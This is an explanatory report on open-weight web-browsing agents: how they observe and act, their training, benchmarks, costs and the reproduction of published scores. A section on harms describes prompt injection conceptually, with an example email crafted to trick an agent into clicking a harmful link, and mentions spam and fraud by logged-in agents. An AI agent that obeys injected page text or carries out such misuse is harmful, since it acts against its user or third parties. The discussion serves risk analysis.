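# Open-weight web-browsing agents: reproducing their results and testing their misuse and prompt-injection risks

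## What a web agent is and what "open" means for one

A web agent is a program that operates a web browser for a person. The person states a task in ordinary language, such as reserving a hotel room or comparing the price of eggs at two shops. A large language model, often one that accepts images as well as text, works through the task by reading pages, clicking and typing, then reports a result.

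OpenAI, Google and other companies offer web agents as hosted services. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups also published smaller web-agent models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and run the model on their own machines. Two well-documented families are Fara, from Microsoft Research, and MolmoWeb, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Their models have between 4 and 27 billion parameters. The smallest of the newer Fara models fits on a single data-centre graphics card, according to its model card, *Fara1.5 4B* (Microsoft Research, 2026).

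### The loop

A web agent works in a loop of observing, thinking and acting. Ai2's announcement of the MolmoWeb models, *MolmoWeb* (2026), gives the example of finding the cheapest nonstop flights from Seattle to Tokyo. On each pass, the MolmoWeb model receives the instruction, a screenshot of the visible part of the page, the page's address and title, and a record of up to ten earlier steps (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, *MolmoWeb*, 2026). It returns a short piece of structured text, with one field for a "thought" (a sentence or so of reasoning) and another for a single browser action. Software outside the model carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the next pass begins.

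Here are three steps from such a run. The pages and numbers are invented, but the inputs and actions follow MolmoWeb's format.

| Step | The model receives | Thought it returns | Action it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The instruction, a screenshot of an empty page, no history | "I need a flight search site." | `goto(...)` with the site's address |
| Later, with the search form filled in | The instruction, a screenshot of results that include flights with stops, the address and title, the earlier steps | "I will tick the nonstop filter." | `mouse_click(12.50, 38.20)` |
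| Last | The instruction, a screenshot of nonstop flights sorted by price, the address and title, the earlier steps | "The first result is the cheapest." | `send_msg_to_user(...)` with the airline and fare |

The two numbers in the click are percentages of the window's width and height. In a window 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, the click lands 160 pixels from the left edge and 275 from the top.

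The table skips most of the work. MolmoWeb needs one action to click on a text box, another to type in it and a third to submit, so a form with two airports and two dates takes a while. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, print a complete run in which their 9-billion-parameter model checked whether a Legoland hotel in California had a room for given dates. It took 16 steps, four of them clicks on the arrow that moves the calendar forward a month. (The hotel was sold out.)

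The flight task's instruction also gives no travel dates. An agent can guess them or ask the user, and developers have to train it to do one or the other.

The model has no memory between passes beyond what its input contains. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, write this down formally. Call the user's request $q_0$, and let step $t$ consist of an observation $o_t$, a thought $r_t$ and an action $a_t$. The full sequence of these is the trajectory. At each step the model estimates

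$$P(r_t, a_t \mid q_0, o_0, r_0, a_0, \ldots, o_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

the probability of each possible next thought and action given everything so far. In practice "everything" is too much, because one screenshot can take up thousands of tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. Fara-7B therefore receives only the three most recent screenshots, along with all the earlier thoughts and actions as text. A fare that was on screen five steps ago is lost unless the model wrote it down. Fara-7B has a "memorize" action for this. MolmoWeb has no such action and sometimes records facts in its thoughts instead, though Gupta and colleagues concede that it does not do so reliably.

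### How the page reaches the model

Fara and MolmoWeb take screenshots as input and output coordinates for clicks. The models have to read text from an image and click small targets, so they can misread a fare or miss a button.

Other agents use the accessibility tree, a structured text description of a page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers. Each element the agent can operate has a number, and the model returns that number instead of a position. To tick the nonstop filter, the model returns something like "click element 47", and the software looks up where element 47 is. The model therefore doesn't have to read pixels or work out where on the screen to click. However, website developers often neglect these trees, and Awadallah and colleagues found while building Fara-7B that a tree can be missing altogether or full of hidden elements that do nothing. Trees are also long,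 at tens of thousands of tokens for a single page according to Gupta and colleagues.

A hybrid format called set-of-marks sends the model the tree and a screenshot with a box around each numbered element. The model can see the page's layout and still answer with a number. The gaps in the tree remain, and the model can return a number that matches no element.

Both teams still used accessibility trees to produce training data. A stronger teacher model completed tasks by choosing elements by number, and the developers converted those numbers into screen coordinates so that the smaller model could learn the same behaviour from screenshots alone.

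Text is still the more common input in practice. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 open-source web-agent projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars each. About 68% could give the model a page as structured text, and about 40% could use screenshots or rendered layouts; some supported both. The choice affects security because a text description can include hidden or off-screen text that a person viewing the page would not see.

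### What the agent can do

The list of permitted actions is short. Fara1.5 has 17:

- pointer and keyboard actions: four kinds of click, dragging, moving the cursor, typing, pressing keys, and scrolling in two directions;
- browser actions: opening an address, running a web search, going back a page;
- actions that manage the run: storing a fact, asking the user a question, waiting, and ending the task with an answer.

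MolmoWeb has 13. It can open and switch between tabs, which Fara1.5's list does not include, but it has no dedicated search action.

Small differences in these lists change what an agent can safely do. Fara-7B, the older model, had no action for asking a question, so when it needed the user's consent it could only stop and hand back control. Fara1.5 can ask, wait for the reply and continue.

### The model and the harness

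A model only turns input into text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to open a browser and carry out commands such as `mouse_click(12.50, 38.20)`. Wu and colleagues divide the harness's work into four stages: interpreting the user's goal, turning the web page into input for the model, organising the reasoning and planning, and carrying out the chosen action.

Designs differ at every stage. In 85% of the projects that Wu and colleagues surveyed, a language model first turned the user's request into a structured goal, while the other 15% passed the request on as typed. About 27% divided planning, execution or checking among several model roles, and the rest used a single decision loop. The harness also sets limits, such as how many old screenshots to keep and how many steps to allow.

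A success rate therefore measures a model and its harness together. Even the step limit affects it. When Gupta and colleagues raised the limit from 30 to 100 for an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, its score on WebVoyager, a set of test tasks on live websites, rose from 74.4% to 85.6%. Security results also depend on both, as Wu and colleagues found statistically significant effects of the harness, the model and their combination.

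Safeguards can be built into the model or into the software around it, and anyone who downloads a model should find out which. Ai2's public demonstration of MolmoWeb works only on approved websites, rejects requests that a separate Google service flags as unsafe, and blocks actions on password and credit-card fields. Ai2 says these restrictions are part of the demonstration and not the model, so a person who downloads the weights gets none of them. Microsoft similarly recommends running Fara1.5 inside MagenticLite, a separate program that isolates the browser from the rest of the user's machine, logs every action and lets the user stop the agent at any time, but the weights work without it.

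### Degrees of openness

"Open" can refer to the harness, the weights, the training data or all of these, and a project's own label often leaves it unclear.

A hosted model such as OpenAI's computer-use-preview is at the closed end. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send it screenshots and receive actions. Outsiders can measure how the service behaves on a given day, but they cannot examine the model or its training data. The company can also change or withdraw the model.

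An agent that runs on an open-source harness but calls a closed model is not an open agent, though it is easy to mistake for one. The Gemini-based agent mentioned above is an example. Ai2 has published the code for running agents of this type, and anyone can read or change it, but a model on Google's servers makes every decision. The contents of each page the agent visits also go to those servers, so some users with confidential data can't use it.

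Microsoft published the weights of Fara-7B, the code for running it and a new benchmark of 609 tasks, but not the roughly 145,000 trajectories on which it trained the model. Gupta and colleagues therefore class the dataset as closed. Users can run Fara-7B, study it and train it further, but they cannot check which websites or tasks it learned from. On 22 July 2026, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues announced in an update to their project page *Fara1.5* that the weights of Fara-7B's successor were also public, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use.

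MolmoWeb is a fully open release, meaning it includes the weights, training data, training code and evaluation code. Ai2 released the weights and data on 24 March 2026 and the full codebase on 10 April, when it also asked earlier users to download the data again because the data had changed.

Even this release depended on closed models. Agents built on Gemini models produced the trajectories that make up just over half of MolmoWeb's training mixture, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checked some of their work. Another team can retrain MolmoWeb on the published data, but could regenerate that data only if Google and OpenAI still offered the same models.

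### Three sources of harm

An agent that can click and type can do damage that a chatbot cannot. In the Fara-7B report, Awadallah and colleagues sort the risks by where the harm comes from, following OpenAI's 2025 safety document for its Operator agent.

Misuse is when the user asks the agent for something harmful. The report's example is a request to buy illegal drugs online. The user is the adversary and chooses the wording of the request. If the agent runs on the user's own machine, the user also controls the harness. The main defence inside the model is training it to refuse.

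The model may also make a mistake during a harmless task, such as sending an email to the wrong person. No adversary is involved, and the user is often the one who suffers. Microsoft's main safeguard is to train its agents to stop at critical points, where they need the user's information or consent. An agent can look up the fare to Tokyo without reaching a critical point, but buying the ticket requires it to stop. In one training example for Fara-7B, the task is to subscribe to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The agent finds the plans, notes the price, clicks on the free trial and stops at the sign-in page, because only the user can supply the credentials.

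The remaining source is a hostile website. The user's request is innocent, and the adversary is whoever wrote the content that the agent encounters, who need not be the site's owner. In the report's example, the user asks the agent to check their email, and a stranger who knew the address has sent a message written to mislead the agent into clicking a harmful link. The attack is a prompt injection when the agent treats text or images on a page as instructions, against the user's wishes. Wu and colleagues distinguish this from deceptive design, which relies on misleading buttons or social engineering and contains no hidden instructions.

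The three are worth keeping apart because success against one implies little about the others. An agent that obeyed its user's every request and no one else's would be immune to prompt injection, but it would also carry out any harmful task the user gave it. An agent that refused every criminal request could still email the wrong person by mistake.

Open weights affect both reproducibility and misuse. Downloaded weights stay the same, so a second team can run the same model a year later, while a hosted model may have changed or been withdrawn. A company that hosts a model can respond to misuse after release by blocking an account or adding a filter. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can choose the harness and train the model further. An attacker can also test a prompt injection in private on the same model that a victim runs. Users' control over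 the model has legitimate uses too, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists several, including keeping sensitive data on their own premises and letting security teams inspect and adapt a model for their own defence.

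## Choosing an open-weight web agent: abilities, failures and cost

Fara and MolmoWeb were built by training a small general model, which could already read text and images, to imitate a stronger agent. Much of what they can and can't do follows from this training and the model it started from.

### Learning from a teacher model

A teacher model attempts many browsing tasks. Verifiers, usually other language models, check the trajectories and discard the failures. The developers then train the small model on the remaining trajectories to produce the teacher's thought and action at each step.

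For Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues also automated task writing, using language models to propose things a visitor might want to do on a given web page. Before the team tightened its criteria, up to 29% of the proposals were impossible to carry out or check, such as making a phone call or booking a flight with no destination. A group of agents then attempted the tasks, and most attempts failed. For flights, 3% of attempts were verified as successful, or 11% when the team ran its browsers through Browserbase, a commercial hosting service. Three language-model verifiers decided which attempts to keep. They agreed with human reviewers 83.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 16.7%, so Fara-7B was probably trained on some failed attempts too.

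For Fara1.5, Microsoft switched to a single stronger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Awadallah and colleagues gave it the same actions that the small models would have, and sometimes restricted it further so that a small model could learn its behaviour. For example, it could not skip a site's search form by writing a complicated web address. Another model played the user and answered its questions. A trajectory entered the training set only if it reached the right result without wasted steps and the agent consulted the simulated user at critical points. The final mixture has about 2 million samples, 0.1% of which are instruction-following or safety examples.

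An agent in training should not send real emails or apply for real jobs, so the team built six synthetic sites, including an email client, a calendar and a marketplace. A coding agent wrote each one from recordings of the original site in use, and people tested it. Early versions tended to have buttons that did nothing. The team filled the email site with the correspondence of a fictional IT firm. The team controlled the database, so it could compare the records before and after each attempt to check that the agent had done what the task required and nothing else.

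MolmoWeb's main teacher model was Gemini 3 Flash, which used accessibility trees instead of screenshots. Gupta and colleagues collected 70,000 trajectories from Gemini working alone and 35,000 from a group of models that divided up planning, acting and checking. For another 16,000, a script followed known links through a site, and a language model then wrote a task to match the route. Crowdworkers contributed 36,000 more with a browser extension that recorded their clicks and typing.

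Human recordings were less useful for training than the teacher's trajectories. Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 trajectories from each source, using the same task instructions, and trained a model on each set. The model trained on the teacher's trajectories scored 53.0% on WebVoyager, and the one trained on human trajectories scored 35.4%. The team suspects that people wander on unfamiliar sites, while an agent reading the accessibility tree takes a more direct route. In another comparison, adding 28,000 human trajectories to 106,000 synthetic ones raised the WebVoyager score by 0.7 points and lowered the Online-Mind2Web score by 0.6 points. A company that plans to record its own staff should test a small batch before paying for thousands.

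### How much data is enough

Good filtering can make up for a small dataset. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) generated training data on WebArena, a set of six self-hosted websites that includes a shop, a forum and a copy of GitLab. They split the work into the roles human annotators would have, and used Gemini 3 Pro for all of them. The model invented user personas, explored the sites and wrote 3,000 tasks, each with a hint about what success would look like. It then attempted the tasks without seeing the hints, which were used only to judge the attempts. Lù and Reddy trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the 2,322 attempts that passed.

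The trained model completed 41.5% of 381 test tasks that people had written, up from 31.0% before training. That equals the score of an untrained Qwen3.5 model three times its size, though the teacher itself reached 51.2%. Lù and Reddy also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Training data | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| None (the original 9B model) | 31.0% |
| All 2,322 filtered trajectories | 41.5% |
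| 1,430 filtered trajectories | 40.2% |
| 715 filtered trajectories | 37.0% |
| 2,999 trajectories, failures included | 37.0% |
| 2,322 filtered trajectories without the teacher's reasoning | 33.6% |

Keeping failed trajectories in the training data lowered performance as much as removing more than two-thirds of the good data. Removing the teacher's written reasoning eliminated most of the gain. The hints added 2.4 points in a smaller comparison with 600 trajectories per model.

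The choice of teacher also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded more often when Lù and Reddy reduced how much it could reason. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on four of the six sites.

Some of what the small model learned carried over to software it had never seen. On basic tasks in ServiceNow, a business platform, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. On longer ServiceNow workflows it rose only from 2.2% to 9.7%, while the teacher reached 41.6%. Imitation seems to teach form-filling and table-reading more easily than carrying out a long plan. Lù and Reddy did not check their judge's false positives against human labels, which limits how far the result extends. Their model also receives the accessibility tree along with the screenshot, so its gains may not carry over fully to agents that see only pixels.

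Awadallah and colleagues describe the teacher's score as an upper bound for a model trained by imitation alone. Newer projects add reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and training reinforces what worked. Ai2 used it for MolmoWeb 2, which it announced on 2 December in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026). *MolmoWeb 2* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a machine-written news summary of the announcement, reports that the agent practised on live sites and a judge model scored each complete attempt. Ant Group's Venus Team used reinforcement learning on recorded steps to train separate special­ist models for web, mobile and desktop use, then merged them into one model (*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, 2026).

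### What the benchmarks test

WebVoyager originally had 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, mostly searches and lookups. Many have become outdated, so Microsoft removed about 48 impossible tasks and updated the dates in about 50 more. Other developers have since adopted the resulting set of 595. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, decides whether the agent succeeded.

Online-Mind2Web has only 300 tasks, fewer than the previous benchmark, but they cover 136 sites. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that maintains it, grades difficulty by the number of steps a person needed, with up to five for an easy task and 11 or more for a hard one. Awadallah and colleagues object that about a quarter of the instructions only ask the agent to "browse", "find" or "view" something, so the benchmark partly measures navigation rather than whether the agent can finish a job.

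Microsoft created the WebTailBench benchmark to fill that gap and published it with Fara-7B. Its tasks cover 11 categories, including several that other benchmarks neglect, such as job applications and property searches. Eight categories test one skill at a time. The three harder categories are buying two items, comparing prices between shops, and "compositional" tasks that chain several steps. In one compositional task, the agent must find the unemployment rate that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has predicted and work out how far it exceeds the US maximum in 2001. Version 1.5 scores agents separately on taking the right intermediate steps and reaching the right final state.

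### Scores, and how open agents compare with closed ones

The table below gives published success rates on the two benchmarks that most developers report. It includes three general-purpose models (Qwen3.6-27B, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash) and, at the bottom, some closed systems for comparison. The last three rows come from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* ranking, last updated on 16 April 2026.

| Agent | Reported by | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
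|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | Microsoft | 73.5% | 34.1% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | Ai2 | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Fara1.5-4B | Microsoft | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Fara1.5-9B | Microsoft | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | Microsoft | 88.6% | 72.3% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Ant Group | 90.8% | 74.0% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | Ant Group | 93.4% | 78.3% |
| MolmoWeb 2 4B | Ai2 | – | 60.3% |
| MolmoWeb 2 27B | Ai2 | 94.2% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Ant Group | 84.3% | 55.3% |
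| Kimi-K2.6 | Ant Group | 76.8% | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Ai2 | 95.4% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 as Fara1.5's teacher | Microsoft | 93.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in the Agent Browser Protocol harness | Steel.dev | – | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own set-up | Steel.dev | – | 93.0% |
| Browser Use Cloud | Steel.dev | – | 97.0% |

Rows from different developers are only roughly comparable, because the judge, the harness and the date all vary. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores 90.5% in the table but 65.8% in Ai2's comparison, where GPT-6 Luna was the judge. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports 38.0% on Online-Mind2Web for its own 9-billion-parameter agent, but it used a smaller judge model, so this score does not show that the agent is worse than Fara1.5-9B.

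Still, some of the differences are too large to attribute to the judge. Fara1.5-9B scored nearly twice as high as Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web when the same company tested both. Specialised training also makes a large difference at the same model size. UI-Venus-2-27B scores 23 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B, the general model it started from. WebVoyager is now too easy to distinguish the best agents, several of which score above 90%.

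Microsoft's comparison makes Fara1.5 look closer to the best closed systems than it is. On Online-Mind2Web, Fara1.5-27B beats three older systems: OpenAI's Operator (58.3%), Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (57.3%) and Yutori's Navigator n1 (64.7%). The only recent closed model in the table, GPT-5.4, is Fara1.5's teacher and scores 11 points higher. The best systems in Steel.dev's April ranking lead Fara1.5-27B by 18 to 25 points, but Steel.dev ranks complete set-ups, with their tools and policies, so some of that lead comes from the harness rather than the model.

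By autumn 2026 the strongest open-weight agents had narrowed the gap with closed models. UI-Venus-2-27B is about five points behind the GPT-5.4 teacher on Online-Mind2Web and level with it on WebVoyager. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long, multi-site tasks, it met every requirement on 66.3% of tasks. MolmoWeb 2 27B did so on 46.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 44.5% and GPT-5.4 on 33.5%. The best open agents match or beat the closed models of early 2026 on some web tests, at least when those models run without a specialised harness. These results don't show parity with the closed models of December 2026, because OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 and the ranking is nearly eight months old.

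Large general models are the other open option, and their results are uneven. Kimi-K2.6 trails Fara1.5-4B on WebVoyager but scored 74.4% on REAL, a benchmark of 112 tasks on replicas of well-known web applications, with results checked in code. Qwen3.6-27B scored 27.3% on REAL, and UI-Venus-2-27B scored 80.2%. The Venus Team's web comparison includes no DeepSeek model. GLM-5.3-Flash has the highest WebVoyager score in the table. Its developer, Zhipu AI, has published the weights of other GLM models, but anyone who picks this one should first check whether that exact version can be downloaded and on what terms.

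### Where the agents fail

Average scores hide large differences between tasks. On the original WebTailBench, Fara-7B completed 53.8% of hotel tasks and 52.4% of single-item shopping tasks, but only 28.0% of job searches and applications, 23.6% of property searches and 23.0% of compositional tasks. Property searches were hard for every agent, including one built on GPT-5 (34.0%). Awadallah and colleagues attribute this to property sites' defences against bots.

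Fara1.5-9B is better than Fara-7B at these unusual tasks, though by less than you would expect from its Online-Mind2Web score. On WebTailBench v1.5, it scores 64.5% for process and 32.3% for outcome, compared with outcome scores of 24.1% for Fara-7B and 57.4% for GPT-5.4. An agent can do well on process but fail on outcome if, for example, it finds the right product in the right shop and applies the right filters, but puts the wrong size in the basket. The outcome score is therefore the more useful one for anyone who needs finished bookings.

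Gupta and colleagues report that MolmoWeb struggles with instructions that contain many constraints or search filters, and that it does best when the user names the website. It misreads small text and has trouble with questions about long passages. It also makes mistakes when dragging, hovering and scrolling inside part of a page, because these actions are rare in its training data. Sometimes its action doesn't match its thought. For example, the thought includes typing a search term and pressing Enter, but the action only presses Enter.

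Agents also get stuck, repeatedly clicking the same spot or scrolling with no effect. This happens more on longer tasks, and it affects even the strong teacher models used to generate training data. Microsoft removed up to 25% of completed shopping-list trajectories from the data for Fara-7B because the agent had looped, compared with 7.5% for single items. A model that always picks its most probable next token tends to repeat a failed action, whereas a little randomness can break the loop. MolmoWeb scored 61.4% on WebVoyager without randomness and 68.5% with the settings that Gupta and colleagues recommend (a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8). Setting the temperature to zero to make results repeatable will therefore make this agent perform worse.

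Running several attempts and keeping the best one helps more. With four attempts per task, MolmoWeb-8B's score rises from 78.2% to 94.7% on WebVoyager and from 35.3% to 60.5% on Online-Mind2Web. However, these scores rely on the benchmark's own judge to select the best attempt. In ordinary use, something else has to identify the successful attempt, and it will sometimes be wrong. The method also suits only tasks that change nothing, because four successful attempts to book a table would create four bookings.

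### Sites behind a login

Fara1.5's largest improvement is on tasks that need an account. On Fara1.5's six synthetic sites, Fara-7B completed an average of 18.8% of tasks, Fara1.5-9B completed 71.8%, and the GPT-5.4 teacher completed 79.4%. On the email site, completion rose from 16.4% with Fara-7B to 77.3% with Fara1.5-9B.

Fara1.5-9B had trained on the test sites, though not on the test tasks, while Fara-7B had trained only on the open web. The comparison therefore shows that skill on public pages does not carry over easily to private applications, and that training on copies of such applications fixes this for the ones copied. It is weaker evidence of how Fara1.5-9B would perform on a real email service with a different layout.

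Awadallah and colleagues tested whether training on a copy of a website transfers to the original. They built replicas of four WebVoyager sites (Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub and Hugging Face), trained a model on them and ran it on the live versions. It scored 83.4%, against 73.4% for a model trained on a small amount of data from other sites. This supports transfer, but because the four sites are open to anyone, it doesn't show how well an agent would perform inside someone's real account.

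If the skill does transfer, the agent becomes much more useful. Most errands end with a step that requires logging in, such as sending an email, accepting an invitation or submitting an application, and an agent that can only search leaves that step to its user.

The same step makes misuse easier. An agent that can send email can also send spam or fraudulent messages, and one that can manage marketplace listings can post fake ones. Lù and Reddy raise this concern about their own model, citing spam and scraping. Logged-in sessions also make mistakes and successful prompt injections more harmful, because the agent can access private messages and act in the user's name.

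### Cost per task

Small models are cheap to run. In late 2025, Awadallah and colleagues calculated costs by multiplying the number of tokens each agent used by the market price per token. The percentages in this table are success rates. The two agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 used set-of-marks input.

| Agent | WebVoyager | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | $0.025 per task, 73.5% | $0.069 per task, 38.4% |
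| GPT-4o agent | $0.302 per task, 65.1% | $0.418 per task, 30.8% |
| GPT-5 agent | $0.316 per task, 90.6% | $0.595 per task, 60.4% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | $0.913 per task, 70.9% | $1.523 per task, 25.7% |

Fara-7B costs about a twelfth as much to run on WebVoyager as the GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents. It takes about as many steps as they do, so the saving comes mainly from its lower price per token. Each task on WebTailBench costs nearly three times as much as one on WebVoyager because the tasks are longer and the agent processes its history again at every step.

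These prices are now a year old. Fara-7B used about 124,000 input tokens and 1,100 output tokens per WebVoyager task, so $0.025 per task works out to roughly 20 cents per million tokens, which readers can replace with today's price. Fara1.5 has the same three-screenshot limit, which suggests similar token use, but its 27-billion-parameter version costs more per token to run. The calculation excludes the hosted browser and any supervisor's time.

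A more recent figure for a closed model comes from *SeeAct*, a results page on Princeton University's HAL leaderboard. It lists a cost of $171.07 for a run of GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, or 57 cents each, with 42.3% success. The leaderboard's operators said in a notice of 5 October 2026 on its page for the benchmark, *Online Mind2Web*, that double counting had exactly doubled some models' reported costs. GPT-5's true cost per task is therefore either 57 or about 29 cents, before any discount for cached input. Neither cost would much change the conclusions drawn from the late-2025 figures.

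The cheaper agent isn't always the cheaper choice, because failures cost something too. Let $c$ be the price of an attempt, $p$ the chance of success and $F$ the cost of noticing and repairing a failure. The expected cost of a task is then

$$c + (1 - p)F.$$

With the WebTailBench figures, Fara-7B costs $0.069 + 0.616F$ dollars and the GPT-5 agent costs $0.595 + 0.396F$ dollars. The costs are equal when $F$ is about 2.40 dollars, or about five minutes of work at 30 dollars an hour. If a failed task takes longer than that to fix, the GPT-5 agent is cheaper. For bulk lookups that software can check, $F$ is close to zero and Fara-7B is much cheaper.

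Further training is also affordable. Microsoft paid about $1 for each verified trajectory in Fara-7B's training set. At that price, a dataset the size of Lù and Reddy's would cost a few thousand dollars, not counting the computing time for training.

### Which agent for which job

For lookups and simple comparisons on public sites, a 4- or 9-billion-parameter agent is often enough, particularly if the instruction names the site. UI-Venus-2-9B has the best scores at that size. UI-Venus-2-27B and MolmoWeb 2 27B are candidates for long tasks across several sites. For filling in forms or acting inside an account, Fara1.5 has a practical advantage because Microsoft trained it to ask for missing details and for approval. If a mistake would have serious consequences, a person should check the final step before any of these agents completes it.

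Memory limits which models a machine can run. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights take about 8 gigabytes for a 4-billion-parameter model, 18 for 9 billion and 54 for 27 billion, and screenshots and history need more. A good consumer graphics card can hold the smaller two models, but the largest needs a data-centre card or compression. Compression can change a model's behaviour, so the compressed version needs separate testing.

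Openness may narrow the choice further. For a researcher who needs the training data, the options are MolmoWeb and MolmoWeb 2. According to Ai2's *MolmoWeb 8B*, MolmoWeb has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, though Ai2 says the model is intended for research and education. Ant Group released UI-Venus-2's weights and evaluation tools. A company that only wants to run and adapt a model can use Fara1.5, which has an MIT licence.

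UI-Venus-2-27B and MolmoWeb 2 27B score three points apart on Online-Mind2Web, in tests run by two developers. That gap is too small to decide between them. Running both on a few dozen of the user's own tasks will be more informative.

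## Repeating a published success rate on live websites

Fara-7B's published score on WebVoyager is 73.5%, but someone who runs the same weights on the same benchmark today could score ten points lower without doing anything wrong. The score also depends on the tasks, their dates, the browser, the step limit, the retry rule, the sampling settings, the judge and the number of runs. It is best to decide and record all of these before the first run, because people are tempted to adjust them after a disappointing score.

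### The model, the tasks and their dates

The software that runs a model can change even after its weights have been downloaded. Awadallah and colleagues' code repository for Fara-7B therefore lists exact versions of vLLM, the program that serves the model, and PyTorch, the library vLLM runs on. A newer combination of the two can crash.

Closed models can change, so the dates of use matter as well. Awadallah and colleagues ran OpenAI's models for comparison in October and November 2025. Model names can also be misreported. The Fara-7B paper gives a WebVoyager score of 90.6% for an agent built on GPT-5, while the repository lists the same score for "GPT-4o-0513". The paper is probably right, since its discussion refers to GPT-5 throughout, so anyone working from the repository alone would probably test the wrong model.

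The success rate also depends on the version of the task list. Fara-7B scored 73.5%, or about 437 successes, on Microsoft's corrected list of 595 WebVoyager tasks. The same number of successes on the original 643 would give 68.0%, counting the impossible tasks that Microsoft removed as failures. If the agent had also failed the 50 or so tasks with updated dates, its score would have been about 11 points below the published 73.5%.

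The new dates have now expired as well. One revised task asks for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2026. Anyone repeating the test has to change the dates again, which can make a task easier or harder because hotel availability, for example, varies from week to week. Microsoft put the date 31 August 2025 in the name of its task file, so it is at least clear which tasks its evaluators ran. WebTailBench's first tasks expired in November 2025. Microsoft published a second version in May 2026, with new dates, revised scoring rubrics and a side-by-side comparison of the old and new tasks.

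Websites also change in ways that updating a task's dates can't fix. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from the 2023 Mind2Web dataset and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They built Online-Mind2Web partly for this reason, and they promise to replace any task that stops working with one of similar difficulty. Two papers that report results on Online-Mind2Web's "300 tasks" may therefore have used slightly different tasks.

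The starting page and access to web search also matter. Xue and colleagues gave each agent the relevant site's address and told it not to use Google Search. They had found that a very simple agent, which typed one Google query and opened a result, could solve 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. If one team allows web search and another forbids it, they are partly testing different skills.

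### The browser, the step limit and retries

Both the Fara-7B and MolmoWeb teams ran their tests on Browserbase, a browser host. How much such a host helps depends on the sites. When Microsoft was collecting training data, switching to Browserbase raised the share of verified successes on single-item shopping tasks from 9% to 35%. On WebVoyager, the same switch raised the success rate of Microsoft's data-generation system only from 53% to 55%. Awadallah and colleagues warn that WebTailBench almost always needs a host like Browserbase, because many of its airline, shop and ticket sites block an ordinary automated browser.

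Changing the search tool when repeating a test can matter even more, because it can change which model scores higher. *HYPERBROWSECOMP* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 423 difficult research questions in 13 languages. With each company's own search tool, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 31.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.2%. When both used Exa, an outside search service, Gemini answered 22.2% correctly and GPT 26.7%.

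The step limit is easier to copy. Fara-7B and MolmoWeb both used a limit of 100 steps. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added 11 points to the WebVoyager score of an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash. Gupta and colleagues found gains of about 10 points on Online-Mind2Web and on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks, but only 1.4 points on WebTailBench.

Connections drop and pages fail to load, so both teams allowed retries after such errors, up to five for Fara-7B and up to ten for MolmoWeb. If 30% of attempts hit a random browser error, 30% of tasks would never finish without retries. With five retries, the share would be $0.3^6$, or less than one task in a thousand. Allowing ten retries instead of five would therefore let very few additional tasks finish, and retries don't help when a site blocks every visit. In Microsoft's data-generation system, adding retries raised the WebVoyager success rate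 from 49% to 53%.

Fara-7B's evaluators never retried an attempt that had finished with a wrong answer. This rule is essential because retrying wrong answers turns the score into pass@k.

Some tasks will still not finish, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Aji and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.7 Flash in a multi-agent harness called OWL, which broke down on 93 of the 423 questions. It scored 17.7% with the breakdowns counted as wrong and 22.7% with them excluded.

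The same choice probably explains why two Microsoft papers report different scores for the GPT-5 agent on Online-Mind2Web. The Fara-7B paper reports 57.7%. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0%, but on only 276 of the 300 tasks. Counting the missing 24 as failures would lower that to 57.0%. The Fara-7B paper counts unfinished tasks as failures, but the analysis notebook in Microsoft's repository leaves aborted attempts out of its averages, so it tends to give a higher score than the paper's method would.

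### Sampling settings

Adding a little randomness raised MolmoWeb's WebVoyager score from 61.4% to 68.5%. The higher score matches one that Gupta and colleagues report for a 30-step test of a model trained on an earlier version of their data, so neither figure should be compared with MolmoWeb's main result of 78.2%.

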